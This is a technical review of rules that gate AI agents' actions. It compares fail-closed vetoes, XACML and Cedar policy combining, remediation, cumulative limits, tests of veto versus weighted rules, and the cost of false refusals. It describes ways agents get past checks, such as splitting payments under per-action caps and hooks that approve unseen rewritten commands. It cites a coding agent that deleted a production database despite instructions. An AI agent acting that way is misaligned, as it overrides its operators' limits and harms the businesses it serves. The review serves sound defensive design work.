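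Whether an unknown result blocks an action depends on how the designer writes the rule. Lavi gives two versions, one that allows the action if every condition holds and one that allows it if no condition fails. They are equivalent in Lavi's model, where each condition either holds or fails, but they differ once a gate can also return "unknown". If the payee check times out, the first version holds the payment and the second lets it through. Zabolotnii uses the first version, which makes the rule fail-closed.

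Even the first version doesn't protect against an empty list of gates. If there are no gates, then trivially every gate passes, so Besanson's software treats an empty set of responses as "admit". If a company's system failed to load its gates, it would authorise every action, and the company therefore needs a separate rule for that case.

The conjunction returns only yes or no, so the system needs a separate record of what caused a refusal. Besanson records a "winner gate", the one with the most restrictive response, and notes any ties. This label can leave out a second problem. In a simulation with tight budgets, the system held 6,747 of 10,164 orders. The evidence gate held 572 and the resource gate held 6,531, so the two must have overlapped on 356 orders. Raising the budget would not release those orders. Besanson therefore also keeps each gate's verdict, as does Zabolotnii.

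### Deny-overrides and requests that match no rule

Access-control software gave refusals priority long before language models could act. The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), a standard from the consortium OASIS, includes a rule named deny-overrides for combining the results of several policies. Each policy returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or, if an error prevents a decision, Indeterminate. A label on Indeterminate shows what the result could have been without the error: D for Deny, P for Permit and DP for either. The first matching line decides the result:

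1. Any Deny gives Deny.
2. Any Indeterminate{DP} gives Indeterminate{DP}.
3. An Indeterminate{D} together with a Permit or an Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{DP}.
4. Any other Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate{D}.
5. Any Permit gives Permit.
6. Any Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{P}.
7. Anything else gives NotApplicable.

Suppose one policy permits the accounts agent to pay suppliers, and another denies any payment to an unverified bank account. If the verification database is down, the first returns Permit and the second Indeterminate{D}, so the third line gives Indeterminate{DP}. Whether the payment goes through then depends on the enforcement point, the separate XACML component that acts on the result. A deny-biased enforcement point would block the payment because it allows only a Permit, while a permit-biased one would let it through because it blocks only a Deny. The standard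 also defines a base version, whose behaviour is undefined for Indeterminate and NotApplicable. Deny-overrides therefore gives each policy a veto, but the system is fail-closed only if the enforcement point is deny-biased.

XACML has other combining rules with confusingly similar names. Under permit-unless-deny, one Deny overrides every Permit, but errors and missing policies lead to Permit, so the rule has a veto but is not fail-closed. Deny-unless-permit refuses by default, but a single Permit overrides every Deny. An older version of deny-overrides for combining policies turned any error into a Deny, whereas the current version passes the error on. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that adapts XACML for other data formats, keeps the current version.

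Cedar is a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies to agents' tool calls. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* notes that a policy's conditions can refer to a tool's parameters, which could include the amount of a payment. According to Cedar's documentation, a request succeeds only if it satisfies at least one "permit" policy and no "forbid" policy, so a request that satisfies neither kind is denied. Adding a forbid policy therefore never allows a request that was previously denied, although adding a permit policy can.

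AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar denies by default, that forbid overrides permit and that the order of the policies does not matter. Cedar can still fail open, because it skips any policy that causes an error. If missing data causes an error in the forbid policy on unverified accounts, Cedar ignores that policy and the payment goes ahead. The designers chose this so that one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones could not block every request. Cedar's response lists the errors, so the company's own software can still refuse the payment.

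A company could also make verification a condition of the permit policy. An error would then remove the permission, and Cedar would deny the payment by default. But any other permit policy without this condition could still allow the payment, whereas a working forbid policy would block it.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system for company agents with three verdicts. Deny takes precedence over review, and review over allow. An action goes to review if a matching rule asks for it, required evidence is missing or no rule matches. The system reviews unmatched actions rather than refusing them so that new kinds of action are neither silently permitted nor permanently blocked.

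The next table compares the systems in two situations. In the second, a general rule permits the payment but the payee data is missing. Payee verification is a prohibition in XACML and Cedar, and required evidence in VeriWeave Govern.

| System | No rule matches | Payee data is missing |
|---|---|---|
| XACML deny-overrides, deny-biased enforcement | Refused | Refused |
| XACML deny-overrides, permit-biased enforcement | Executed | Executed |
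| Cedar | Refused | Executed, unless the company's software acts on the error |
| VeriWeave Govern | Human review | Human review |

The evidence rule in VeriWeave Govern is non-compensatory. Each requirement needs an accepted item of the right type, so ten weak documents cannot replace one approved change record. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also claim that removing evidence can never create a new authorisation. That holds only if the system accepts or rejects each item independently. Suppose an invoice gives one bank account and a later letter from the supplier gives another. If the system would reject the invoice because the letter contradicts it, an agent could get the payment authorised by withholding the letter.

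Naming the policies behind a refusal does not always explain it. Cedar lists the forbid policies that caused a refusal, but the list is empty when an action is refused by default because no policy matched. XACML can also return a list of policies, but it may include some that did not contribute to the decision. VeriWeave Govern adds examples of changes that would alter the verdict. In one example, an authorised action would go to review if a piece of evidence were removed, and would be refused if it sent secret data to an outside destination.

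### When a gate changes the action

The guarantees so far apply to an action that stays the same while the gates judge it. Some gates change an action so that it will pass, which is called remediation. Crush, a coding agent, lets users add programs called hooks that can block a tool call or rewrite its input. The hooks run in parallel, and any denial blocks the call. If several hooks rewrite the input, the last one in the configuration takes precedence. A hook may therefore approve a command without having seen the version that runs.

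Besanson examines this problem with an agent that orders stock. An evidence gate detects a corrupted unit cost and replaces it with one from a store of trusted values. This changes the value of the order, which an authority gate compares with the agent's spending cap. If q is the quantity, v₀ the corrupted cost, v′ the corrected cost and κ the cap, the order breaches the cap only after the correction when

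q × v₀ ≤ κ < q × v′.

One simulated order had a value of 95.57 before the correction and 148.50 after it, with a cap of 122.03. A system that runs every gate once, on the original order, finds it under the cap and then executes the corrected order, which is over the cap by about 26. If the corrupted cost is instead too high, the system may hold an order whose true value is within the cap.

In one run of 10,164 decisions, 239 orders went ahead in breach of the cap. The average over 30 runs was about 208. Besanson chose the caps to produce breaches, so these counts show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it does in practice. In the published examples, each cap is halfway between the two order values, so every correction that raises the cost causes a breach.

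Besanson's remedy is to judge the action again after changing it:

1. The evidence gate checks the order and corrects the cost if necessary.
2. The system recalculates everything that depends on the cost, such as the order value and the expected spending.
3. In a version with weekly budgets, the resource gate can reduce the quantity of an order that is over budget, and the system recalculates again.
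4. Every gate, including the evidence gate, judges the final order, and the most restrictive response becomes the verdict.

This ensures that every executed order satisfies all the gates at the moment of execution, because the gates have judged the same order that the system executes. The guarantee depends on seven assumptions:

1. **Determinism:** a gate always gives the same response to the same action, evidence, context and internal state.
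2. **Bounded remediation:** the system can change an action only a limited number of times.
3. **Idempotence:** correcting the evidence a second time changes nothing.
4. **Acceptable substitutes:** the replacement evidence satisfies the evidence gate.
5. **Recalculation:** the system updates every derived value that another gate uses.
6. **Final re-evaluation:** every applicable gate judges the final action before execution.
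7. **No concurrent changes:** budgets and other relevant state stay the same between the final evaluation and execution.

The first assumption fails if one of the gates is a language model whose answers vary. The seventh is hard to meet when several agents spend from the same budget. Human approval can also go out of date. In Zabolotnii's scheme, an approval lapses if the context, rules, component, input or output changes before the action, and the action must pass the gates again after approval.

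A company can skip the second evaluation if no remediation can change another gate's verdict on an action that might execute. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in an internal note should not affect a spending cap. If the company is unsure which gates depend on which values, Besanson recommends running all the gates again.

Re-evaluation does not preserve the third property, that an extra gate never makes the system more permissive. Suppose an authority gate holds an order because a corrupted cost makes it look too expensive. Adding an evidence gate that corrects the cost allows the order to go ahead, which is the right result but makes the system more permissive.

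An audit of all 30 runs found no executed order that violated a gate. But the audit used the same gates, so it tested whether the software followed the procedure, not whether the gates could detect every bad order. In the simulations, none of the gates detected costs that were wrong but plausible.

Such errors can also spread through the store of trusted values. The evidence gate adds each value it accepts to the store, so an undetected wrong cost can later be used to "correct" another order. This happened an average of 14.7 times per run in the daily ordering workflow. When the system trusted a new value only after three consistent observations, the average fell to 0.2. Running the gates again would not prevent this, because a plausible wrong value passes every time.

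### When the order of remediation matters

If two gates can each change the action, the result can depend on which goes first. Besanson tested this with the evidence gate, which corrects the cost, and the resource gate, which reduces the quantity. The test used three values for each of five inputs (the quantity, the corrupted cost, the correct cost, the cost budget and the carbon budget). The two orders gave different results for 86 of the 243 combinations.

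For example, an agent wants to buy ten units at a recorded cost of 5 each, but the correct cost is 10. The cost budget is 60 and the carbon budget is 10.

- If the evidence gate goes first, the value of the order rises to 100. The resource gate then reduces the order to five units, worth 50, to fit both budgets.
- If the resource gate goes first, it sees an order worth 50 and leaves the quantity alone. The evidence gate then corrects the cost, and the order for ten units is worth 100.

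The 86 combinations are about 35% of the grid, but the share of real orders affected may differ because the proportion depends on the chosen inputs. When Besanson tried 200 random points within the same range, 150 gave different results. A single counterexample is enough to show that the sequence matters.

This test compared the two changes without a final evaluation. Re-evaluating every gate at the end would prevent the overspending, because the resource gate would hold the order worth 100 for being over budget. The company would still get five units in one case and none in the other. Besanson concludes that the sequence of remediation is part of the policy and that the company should specify it and record any changes.

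A fixed order is enough for these two gates. With three or more, a later change may make an earlier one necessary again, so the process might never finish. Besanson leaves open the general question of when it finishes.

### Limits across a sequence of actions

Besanson's guarantee applies to each action separately, so an agent can still cause harm through a series of actions that all pass. Suppose the only limit on an agent is $5,000 per payment. It can pay a $20,000 invoice in four parts and then keep making $5,000 payments, because the rule judges each one alone. A veto on single actions therefore does not limit the total.

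To limit the total, the system has to keep a running state, a record of past actions that affects the next decision. If T is the amount already authorised and L is the limit, the system authorises a payment of x only when

T + x ≤ L,

and then adds x to T. The total starts at zero and no authorised payment can take it above L, so it never exceeds L. The daily limit of $25,000 in Uchibeke's sample credential is of this kind.

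A $25,000 daily spending limit holds only if all the agents share one running total and the system checks and updates it in a single step. Otherwise, if the agents have already spent $22,000 and two of them each request $3,000 at the same moment, both requests may be checked against the old total and pass, bringing the day's spending to $28,000. Even with a shared total, if the limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $25,000 just before midnight and another $25,000 just after.

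A running total can also invalidate the claim that repetition doesn't matter. If a gate adds the payment to the total every time it runs, evaluating it twice counts the payment twice. The final re-evaluation after remediation would cause this error, so the gate should check the total during evaluation and update it only after the verdict is final. The order of actions also matters. If $5,000 remains and the agent requests $4,000 and $2,000, whichever request comes first succeeds and the other fails.

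Some limits apply to combinations of actions, not amounts. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes an agent that reads public documents, looks up product prices and then queries employees' salaries. The salary data is confidential, and the agent may not transmit it. When the agent later tries to upload something to the cloud, the system checks the upload against the restrictions on everything the agent has read in that session. A gate that receives only the upload could not make this check.

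*ToolGuardian* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that combinations of calls are harder to check than single calls. All three versions of its enforcement system could check single calls when they had the relevant facts. Removing the rules that connect data sources with possible destinations left the decisions on single calls correct, but the system then allowed combinations it should have refused.

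A policy can also specify which sequences of tool calls are allowed. In *Sapien* (2026), the system permits a tool call only if the agent's past calls, followed by the new one, form the beginning of an allowed sequence. For a payment, the sequence might be to confirm a supplier's bank account and then pay that account. *Sapien* can compare values between steps, so confirming one account would not authorise a payment to another. But the check cannot ensure that the agent finishes the sequence. If the last step is to record the payment in the ledger, the agent may pay and then stop without recording it.

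*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, to enforce rules that depend on past events. One such rule allows a change at most once, so an agent that retries a payment because it received no confirmation can't pay twice. The evaluator blocks the action if data is missing or malformed, and a proof shows that it applies the rules correctly for every possible history of events.

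The designer still has to choose which past events a rule takes into account. *LEANGUARD* can apply a rule to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource. A limit of one payment per conversation would not stop an agent from paying the same invoice again in a new conversation, but a limit of one payment per invoice would. *ToolGuardian* likewise reports that most of the effort went into writing and testing the policies, and that the quality of enforcement depends on them.

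*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) relates these systems to older theory on runtime monitors. A monitor that can stop the program it watches can enforce safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce more. The paper lists four ways agents fit poorly with the assumptions behind these results: judgements about whether an action breaks the policy may be wrong, actions may be irreversible, the data that actions carry has no fixed bound, and untrusted content may influence what the agent proposes.

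Irreversibility matters most when a sequence becomes unacceptable only at a late step. Suppose an agent pays a supplier four instalments, and a limit on the running total then blocks the fifth. The limit has held, but the four payments are already gone, and the supplier may not deliver anything until it receives the fifth. To prevent this, the company has to check the whole purchase and reserve the full amount before the first payment.

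## What have tests of these rules found?

A fair comparison of decision rules gives every rule the same check results for the same actions. Otherwise, one rule may do better only because its checks are better. Few studies meet this condition. The studies below count what each rule allows or refuses, mostly in cases that researchers or language models made up for the test, and none measures harm from agents in real use.

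### The same detectors under different rules

Zabolotnii's experiment on coding agents comes closest to a fair test. Each action is a proposed change to a file, and three detectors examine it. One looks for writes outside the files the agent may change, one for secrets such as passwords, and one for interference with the software's tests. Each detector returns 1 if it finds a problem and 0 if it doesn't.

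The 174 cases consist of 87 changes with a deliberate fault, called injections, and 87 similar but harmless changes. The system should block 63 of the injections and refer the other 24 to a human. The test applied three rules to every case: the conjunction, the weighted score and a permissions-only rule. The permissions-only rule checks the stated file path and the format of the change, but not where the path really leads or what the change contains.

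Zabolotnii ran the experiment twice and improved the test detector in between. Where the table gives two numbers, the second comes from the later run.

| Outcome | Conjunction | Score, vendor's example settings | Score, best settings in hindsight | Permissions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, but should be blocked (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Allowed, but should go to a human (of 24) | 7, then 0 | 24 | 7, then 0 | 24 |
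| Refused, but harmless (of 87) | 3, then 2 | 0 | 3, then 2 | 0 |

At the vendor's example settings, no single weight reaches the threshold of 0.6, so no detector can cause a refusal on its own. Only one of the seven classes of fault in the corpus can set off two detectors, and the score stopped 7 of the 12 faults in that class and none in the others. The same settings would have looked better on a corpus with more faults of that class. The figure of 56 missed out of 63 is therefore a result of applying this arithmetic to this corpus, and it doesn't measure how often scores fail in practice. It also doesn't test the vendor's product, because Zabolotnii took the numbers from an example that sorts messages and applied them to code.

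A different threshold removes the gap. Zabolotnii tested 114 settings, combining the six possible orders of the three weights with 19 thresholds. Thirty settings gave the same decision as the conjunction on every case, and agreement ended at a threshold of 0.25, the smallest weight, as expected from the condition for pass/fail signals. In the later run, the best setting and the conjunction both refused two harmless changes because the secret detector mistook encoded text for a secret.

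Such a comparison can easily mislead, as it did at first in this study. Zabolotnii initially measured the score only at the vendor's settings, and it appeared to be generally worse than the conjunction, but the wider search overturned that conclusion. An earlier version of the paper also reported 280 cases. An internal review found that most were near-copies of one another, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the corpus with a different mechanism in each case.

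Some zeros in the table are stronger evidence than others. In both runs, the conjunction allowed none of the 63 injections that required a block. But in the first run it allowed seven changes that weakened the tests and should have gone to a human. Zabolotnii then extended the test detector, and the conjunction allowed no such changes in the second run. That zero is in-sample, because it comes from the same cases that had revealed the detector's gaps. It also shows only that the system didn't allow the changes automatically, not that anyone received a request to review them.

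### Faults that no detector reports

To test the detectors on unfamiliar cases, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex, a coding model from another vendor, write a second corpus. Codex saw the written policy and a short description of the three gates, but not the detectors, the earlier cases or any results. It produced 124 cases, of which 79 were injections and 45 were harmless.

The conjunction allowed 35 of the 79 injections and refused one harmless change. The score allowed the same 35 with the best settings from the first corpus, and 78 with the vendor's settings.

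Zabolotnii then went through the 35 allowed injections:

- Two were errors in the test set-up, and the system refused both once the set-up was right.
- Eleven contained placeholder credentials, which the secret detector ignores by design.
- Six weakened a test in a way that the test detector does not claim to cover.
- Sixteen were real misses: eight disabled tests, seven contained credentials in forms the detector didn't recognise and one disguised a file path.

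Excluding the placeholders and the six uncovered cases leaves 62 of the 79 injections. The system allowed 16 of these, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). This is the better measure of how well the detectors do their stated job. A company that cares about its tests would also count the six changes that weakened them, which gives 22 of 68, or 32%. Zabolotnii wrote the gates and also decided, with the help of an AI coding assistant, which cases to leave out, so the adjudication was not independent.

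Since both rules use the same detectors, the results can be divided into what the rule contributes and what the detectors contribute.

| | 174 cases, first run | Blind cases |
|---|---|---|
| Injections | 87 | 79 |
| Number the score allows at the vendor's settings | 80 | 78 |
| Number of these that the conjunction stops | 73 | 43 |
| Number that both rules allow | 7 | 35 |

The third row results from the choice of rule, although lowering the score's threshold to 0.25 would have had the same effect as switching to the conjunction. The last row results from the detectors, apart from the two set-up errors among the blind cases. The rule caused nearly all the damage on familiar cases, but almost half the damage on unfamiliar cases remained after the rule was corrected.

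No decision rule can replace a missing detector, because a rule uses only the detectors' results. If no detector finds a fault, the faulty change produces the results 0, 0 and 0, the same as a harmless change. The rule must then treat the two changes alike, whether it uses an average, a maximum or a veto, so it could stop the faulty change only by refusing every harmless change as well.

Fail-closed gates do not solve this problem. If the company never thought to check the bank account, the gate will not block the payment for lack of that result.

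Besanson found the same limit in simulated stock orders with eight kinds of data defect. The evidence gate detected five of them every time, and no gate detected the other three. Two of those three were plausible but wrong costs, which Besanson had said in advance the gates could not detect, and the third was a missing record of where the data came from. In a baseline run of 10,164 orders, 514 had one of these three defects, and all 514 went ahead. Besanson also states as a proposition that a combination of gates detects exactly the defects that at least one of its gates detects.

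### Rules that track earlier approvals

Some faults are visible only in an action's history, such as an approval that someone gave before the file changed. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events to test the full contract, which keeps a record of versions, reviews and approvals. It produced the intended outcome in all 18. A version that only required every gate to pass at present, without that record, did so in 12. A version that accepted old approvals after a change did so in 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available did so in 16.

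Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected outcomes, so these numbers show that the contract behaves as specified and which of its parts matter in the chosen examples, but they don't measure reliability.

In a later, stricter test, the task was to decide whether an agent could merge a change into a protected branch, the shared version of a program that only approved changes may enter. Zabolotnii first finalised the policy and the software. A language model that had not seen either implementation then wrote 24 episodes containing 72 attempted actions. Two new sessions of the model GPT-6 Sol labelled each attempt using only the policy and the history of events. They agreed on every label: 30 attempts to allow, 30 to review and 12 to block.

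The contract matched all 72 labels, but so did a separately written baseline with the same access to approvals, deadlines and reviewer capacity. The test therefore gives no evidence that the contract is better than other software that keeps the same record. It also gives no evidence about averages and vetoes, because it did not include a weighted score.

The perfect agreement is probably due more to the clarity of the policy than to either program. Both judges used the same model and assessed whether an attempt followed the policy, not whether the merged code was safe. No episode was deferred for lack of a reviewer, although deferring in that case is one of the features that set the full contract apart in the 18 sequences.

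### How much do the weights matter?

Besanson tested the weights more systematically, using 66 sets of weights at four thresholds, or 264 settings in all. An action passes through three gates, for authority, resources and evidence, each with five possible responses, which gives 125 combinations. In 98 of these, at least one gate escalates or blocks, so the system should hold the action. The worst setting let through 48 of the 98, while the conjunction lets none through by definition.

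The worst case comes from a setting in the grid that gives the resource gate all the weight and the other two none, with a threshold of 0.5. A company that uses three gates is unlikely to choose this setting, because it ignores two of them. The resource gate lets an action run in three of its five responses, so the setting allows 3 × 25 = 75 combinations. In 27 of these, every gate lets the action run. The other 48 should be held.

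Equal weights, however, do almost as badly at the same threshold. The paper does not report the counts below, but they follow from the scores Besanson gives the five responses (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0).

| Lowest average that the rule allows | Combinations it should hold but allows (of 98) | Combinations it should allow but refuses (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 10 |
| Just above 0.75 | 0 | 17 |

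A threshold high enough to enforce every gate's objection also refuses 17 of the 27 combinations that no gate objects to. This small example illustrates the general problem with graded scores. These counts treat all combinations as equally common, so they are not error rates. In most real workflows, the gates would usually all allow an action.

Besanson also reports that, over 30 simulation runs of four scenarios, a weighted score at its most permissive would have let through an average of 13,775.1 held orders per run (95% confidence interval 13,753.5 to 13,796.6). This figure can't be compared with the 48 out of 98, because it counts individual orders and the earlier figure counts combinations of responses.

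The figure is nearly every held order, since the four scenarios held 13,793 in the one run with published totals. Because of the test's design, the authority gate and the resource gate never both objected within the same scenario in that run, so every order had approval from at least one of them. One approval is enough to pass an order if those two gates each have a weight of 0.5, the evidence gate has a weight of zero and the threshold is 0.5. In addition, about 90% of the held orders came from the two scenarios in which Besanson had deliberately set tight budgets or a low spending cap.

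In other tests the weights made little difference. In *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026) simulated a planner that proposes changes to a mobile network, such as switching a cell to sleep mode. Their system combines a weighted risk score with fixed checks, including one for outdated information. If the system requests further evidence, any verifier that examines it can veto the change. When they randomised the score's weights and varied its thresholds, the median share of proposals that led to an unsafe authorisation was 0.72%. The 95th percentile was 2.44%, below their limit of 5%.

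One explanation is that the fixed checks and the vetoes stop most dangerous changes whatever the weights are. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this test without the checks and vetoes, so the test can't confirm that explanation. The simulator also determines which changes count as unsafe.

*POIROT* (2026) concerns a different decision, in which agents vote on which of them caused a failure. Weighting the votes equally changed no result, because the original weights differed too little to reverse any outcome except a near tie.

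*HRGuard* (2026) describes a filter for conversations in which someone tries to manipulate a relationship. It steps in if the score for a single turn or the cumulative score is too high, or if a fixed trigger fires. The researchers replayed the same labelled dialogues with parts of the rule switched off. With one language model, the fixed trigger alone stepped in 45.5% of the time and the full rule 49.5%. With another, the figures were 43.7% and 46.3%. Using only the scores gave essentially the same results as the full rule, because the attackers' scores were already well above the thresholds.

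The attacks in *HRGuard* were blatant enough for either part of the rule to catch most of them, whereas nearly all of Zabolotnii's injections set off only one detector. A conjunction and a lenient average differ most in such cases, so a company would need to know how often its own agents' actions fail exactly one check to predict the effect of changing its rule.

### When language models cast the votes

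De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), two researchers at the bank Grupo Santander, compared a unanimous veto with an average in a setting where the checks are opinions. In their paper, *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, six language-model evaluators judged six proposals for Byzantine consensus protocols, which let a group of computers agree even if some are faulty or malicious. Three evaluators used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three used GPT-4, and each had a speciality, such as proofs, simplicity, novelty or cost.

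Every evaluator used a questionnaire to score each proposal from 0 to 1, recommended accepting or vetoing it, and listed any specific objections. Four procedures then turned these assessments into decisions.

| Procedure | Proposals accepted (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Unanimous veto: accept if no evaluator recommends a veto | 0 |
| Weighted score: accept if the equally weighted average is at least 0.6 | 6 |
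| Intermediate protocol, first version | 2 |
| Intermediate protocol, second version | 3 |

The evaluators designed the intermediate protocol themselves after the unanimous veto had rejected everything. It accepts a proposal only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. No other proposal does at least as well with every evaluator and better with at least one.
2. No evaluator's score for it is too far below the highest score that the evaluator gave to any proposal.
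3. Enough evaluators support it within a limited number of rounds, while the required level of support falls.
4. No specific technical objection remains unresolved.

The second version changed only settings, such as how far a score may fall short, and five of the six evaluators approved the change. The first condition compares a proposal with others, so the protocol would need some adjustment to judge a single payment.

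The difference between none and six comes partly from the inputs, because the unanimous veto used the evaluators' recommendations and the average used their scores. An evaluator could score a proposal at 0.7 and still recommend a veto. A cleaner test would have set a minimum for each score in the average.

The evaluators also used their vetoes on matters such as running costs and complexity, rather than on required conditions. All six proposals had already passed four hard requirements, which covered fault tolerance, the number of messages, checked proofs and the length of the explanation. Many of the evaluators' objections concerned preferences, which a designer can reasonably trade against one another, and it isn't surprising that no proposal satisfied six specialists with different preferences. The result is a reason not to give every evaluator a veto over whatever it dislikes, but it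 isn't evidence against a veto when authorisation is missing.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz measured acceptance, not correctness. Nobody had established which proposals were good, so accepting three instead of two may have been an improvement or a mistake. More acceptances were also what the researchers had asked the evaluators for when they designed the protocol. Each procedure ran once, and the results might differ with another set of proposals or another run of the same models.

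*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested voting rules against human annotations, although the votes were on the quality of models' outputs, not on their actions. Fourteen language models voted on whether each output was valid. Majority rule caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs, because the models were too ready to call an output valid. A "minority veto", which rejected an output if at least four models voted against it, caught 30.9% of the invalid outputs and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

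This is good evidence that a rule can matter, since the models' judgements stayed the same and only the number of votes needed for a rejection changed. It is also evidence that a rule can do little with weak judges, since the minority veto still let through about 69% of the invalid outputs. *Beyond Consensus* attributes the remaining limit to the biases of individual models. No single model had a veto, because a rejection needed four votes.

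### When fewer admissions only mean more refusals

A rule that refuses everything allows no harmful actions, so a count of harmful actions allowed means little without a count of acceptable ones refused. In *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), a study of limits on how autonomous agents select actions, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time in the standard set-up and 48.0% with the gate disabled. In an extreme example of the problem, a strict limit on risk reduced the rate to zero by blocking every decision. By contrast, Zabolotnii's conjunction refused at most 3 of 87 harmless changes in the constructed cases.

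The problem can be harder to see when a rule refuses much but not everything. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests how systems decide which claims to admit to a memory shared by several agents. One judge, a leading language model, admitted only 7.7% of the claims that should have stayed out, while the other judges admitted between 22.8% and 28.5%. But it also withheld 54% of all claims and had the lowest accuracy of any judge, at 41%. Another group of policies, based on whether sources were independent, admitted between 11.9% and 30.6% of false claims but only 5.1% to 12.7% of true ones.

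The same trade-off appears in *ToolGuardian*, which tests three implementations of one policy for vetting tools. A simple heuristic rejected all eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones. A logic program and a language model each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, and gave the eighth malicious tool restricted access. The test covered only 16 tools, so these differences are too small to show which implementation is better.

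Liu and colleagues tried to make such comparisons fairer by tuning seven network-control systems to the same risk limit and then testing them on the same simulated events. In the energy-saving task, their own system scored 3.15. A simpler one, which refuses a change if the current load is above a cut-off, scored 3.86 at almost the same risk. The systems use different evidence as well as different decision rules, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the rules alone.

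The second task was to maintain the promised level of service for different groups of users. Two of the systems tied for the best result, at 85.59%, against 85.34% for the researchers' own system. Those two carried out only 68 and 158 changes in 15.6 million decision periods, so a system could get the top score on this measure by leaving the network almost entirely alone.

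## What does a veto cost, and when is trading off better?

Every veto adds a way for a sound action to be blocked. The harm it prevents may justify that risk, but some criteria are better traded off against others.

### How false refusals add up

A false refusal is the refusal of a sound action. Suppose a payment must pass ten gates, each of which wrongly refuses 2% of sound payments, and their errors are independent. A sound payment then has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7%, chance of passing all ten, so together the gates wrongly refuse about 18% of sound payments. To bring the overall false refusal rate down to 2%, each gate's rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, but a less strict gate usually lets more bad payments through.

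A rule that stops a payment only after two failures would wrongly refuse just 1.6%, but it would let through a payment whose only fault is an unverified payee.

Some agents face far more than ten checks. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to over 2,000 distinct rules. If each action had to pass 1,000 independent gates, and each gate wrongly refused 0.1% of sound actions, the gates together would stop 63% of sound actions.

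The total also depends on whether the gates make mistakes on the same payments. If each of the ten gates wrongly refuses 2% of sound payments, the total is 2% when they all refuse the same ones and 20% when no two gates refuse the same one. An intermediate case is when all ten gates consult the same supplier register, which is unavailable for 1% of payments, and independent errors bring each gate's rate of wrong refusals to 2%. Together, the gates then wrongly refuse about 10.6%.

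Correlation between the gates reduces false refusals, but it can also reduce protection. If the register lists a fraudster's account as genuine, all ten gates may miss the fraud.

The simplest way to measure the total is to run all the gates together on a sample of sound payments and count the refusals, since this accounts for any correlation between the gates' errors. Guarantees about each gate require more data. Lonkar calculates that about 2,995 independent cases without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is at most 0.1%. But ten such results do not give 95% confidence in all ten at once. If the company divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong conclusion equally among ten gates, each gate needs about 5,296 cases without an error.

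False refusals must also be weighed against the losses that vetoes prevent. Pitis and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a firm's production database in April 2026, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited destructive operations. A gate that enforced that rule would have been worth a few delayed commands.

### Delay, overload and the danger of stopping

Automatic checks need not cause much delay. Pitis and colleagues built a verifier from a small language model, and it checked 1,000 criteria against a text of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds on one graphics processor. The verifier gives the same verdict, "not applicable", when a rule is irrelevant to an action and when the record doesn't show whether the action complies. A fail-closed system that treated both cases as unknown could hold nearly every action, because many of the rules would be irrelevant to any given action.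 Pitis and colleagues suggest checking a rule's precondition separately, so that the system can ignore irrelevant rules and refer the unclear ones.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day, one of them fraudulent. The ten independent gates hold about 183 sound payments for human review, which takes about 15 hours at five minutes each. A reviewer who approved every held payment would be right more than 99% of the time, which makes careless approval tempting.

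Lonkar gives a rule for deciding when a review is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that an action is sound, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability that the outcome is still wrong afterwards. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and review has an expected cost of c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

q < 1 − r − c/L.

For a $20,000 payment, with a review cost of $10 and r at 0.5%, review pays off if the payment has less than a 99.45% chance of being sound. If a backlog makes the company miss a $200 discount for early payment, the review costs $210 and the limit falls to 98.45%. A payment with a 99% chance of being sound would then no longer be worth reviewing. Tired reviewers would lower the limit further by increasing r.

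Being overloaded doesn't justify letting the payments through. Lonkar would have the company choose limits in advance for errors and for the share of cases sent for review. If no setting satisfies both limits, the process doesn't qualify for automation, and the company may not relax them after seeing the test results.

A veto needs an acceptable alternative to the action, and doing nothing can itself be dangerous. Ahn (2026) warns in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that blindly stopping a vehicle, a medical device or a critical service can create a new hazard. Ahn therefore wants a safe state specified for each field. For example, a financial system might quarantine a transfer, while a medical system might withhold a final decision but continue to give verified advice.

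### Several signs of one hazard

Some criteria are different signs of the same hazard rather than separate conditions. Suppose a company looks for three signs that a payment request is fraudulent. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Sign | Share of fraudulent requests with it | Share of honest requests with it | Points if present | Points if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank account | 60% | 10% | 1.79 | −0.81 |
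| Marked urgent | 50% | 20% | 0.92 | −0.47 |
| Account in another country | 40% | 10% | 1.39 | −0.41 |

The points for an observation are the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the request is fraudulent divided by its probability if the request is honest. A new account is six times as likely in a fraudulent request as in an honest one, so it scores 1.79 points, the natural logarithm of 6.

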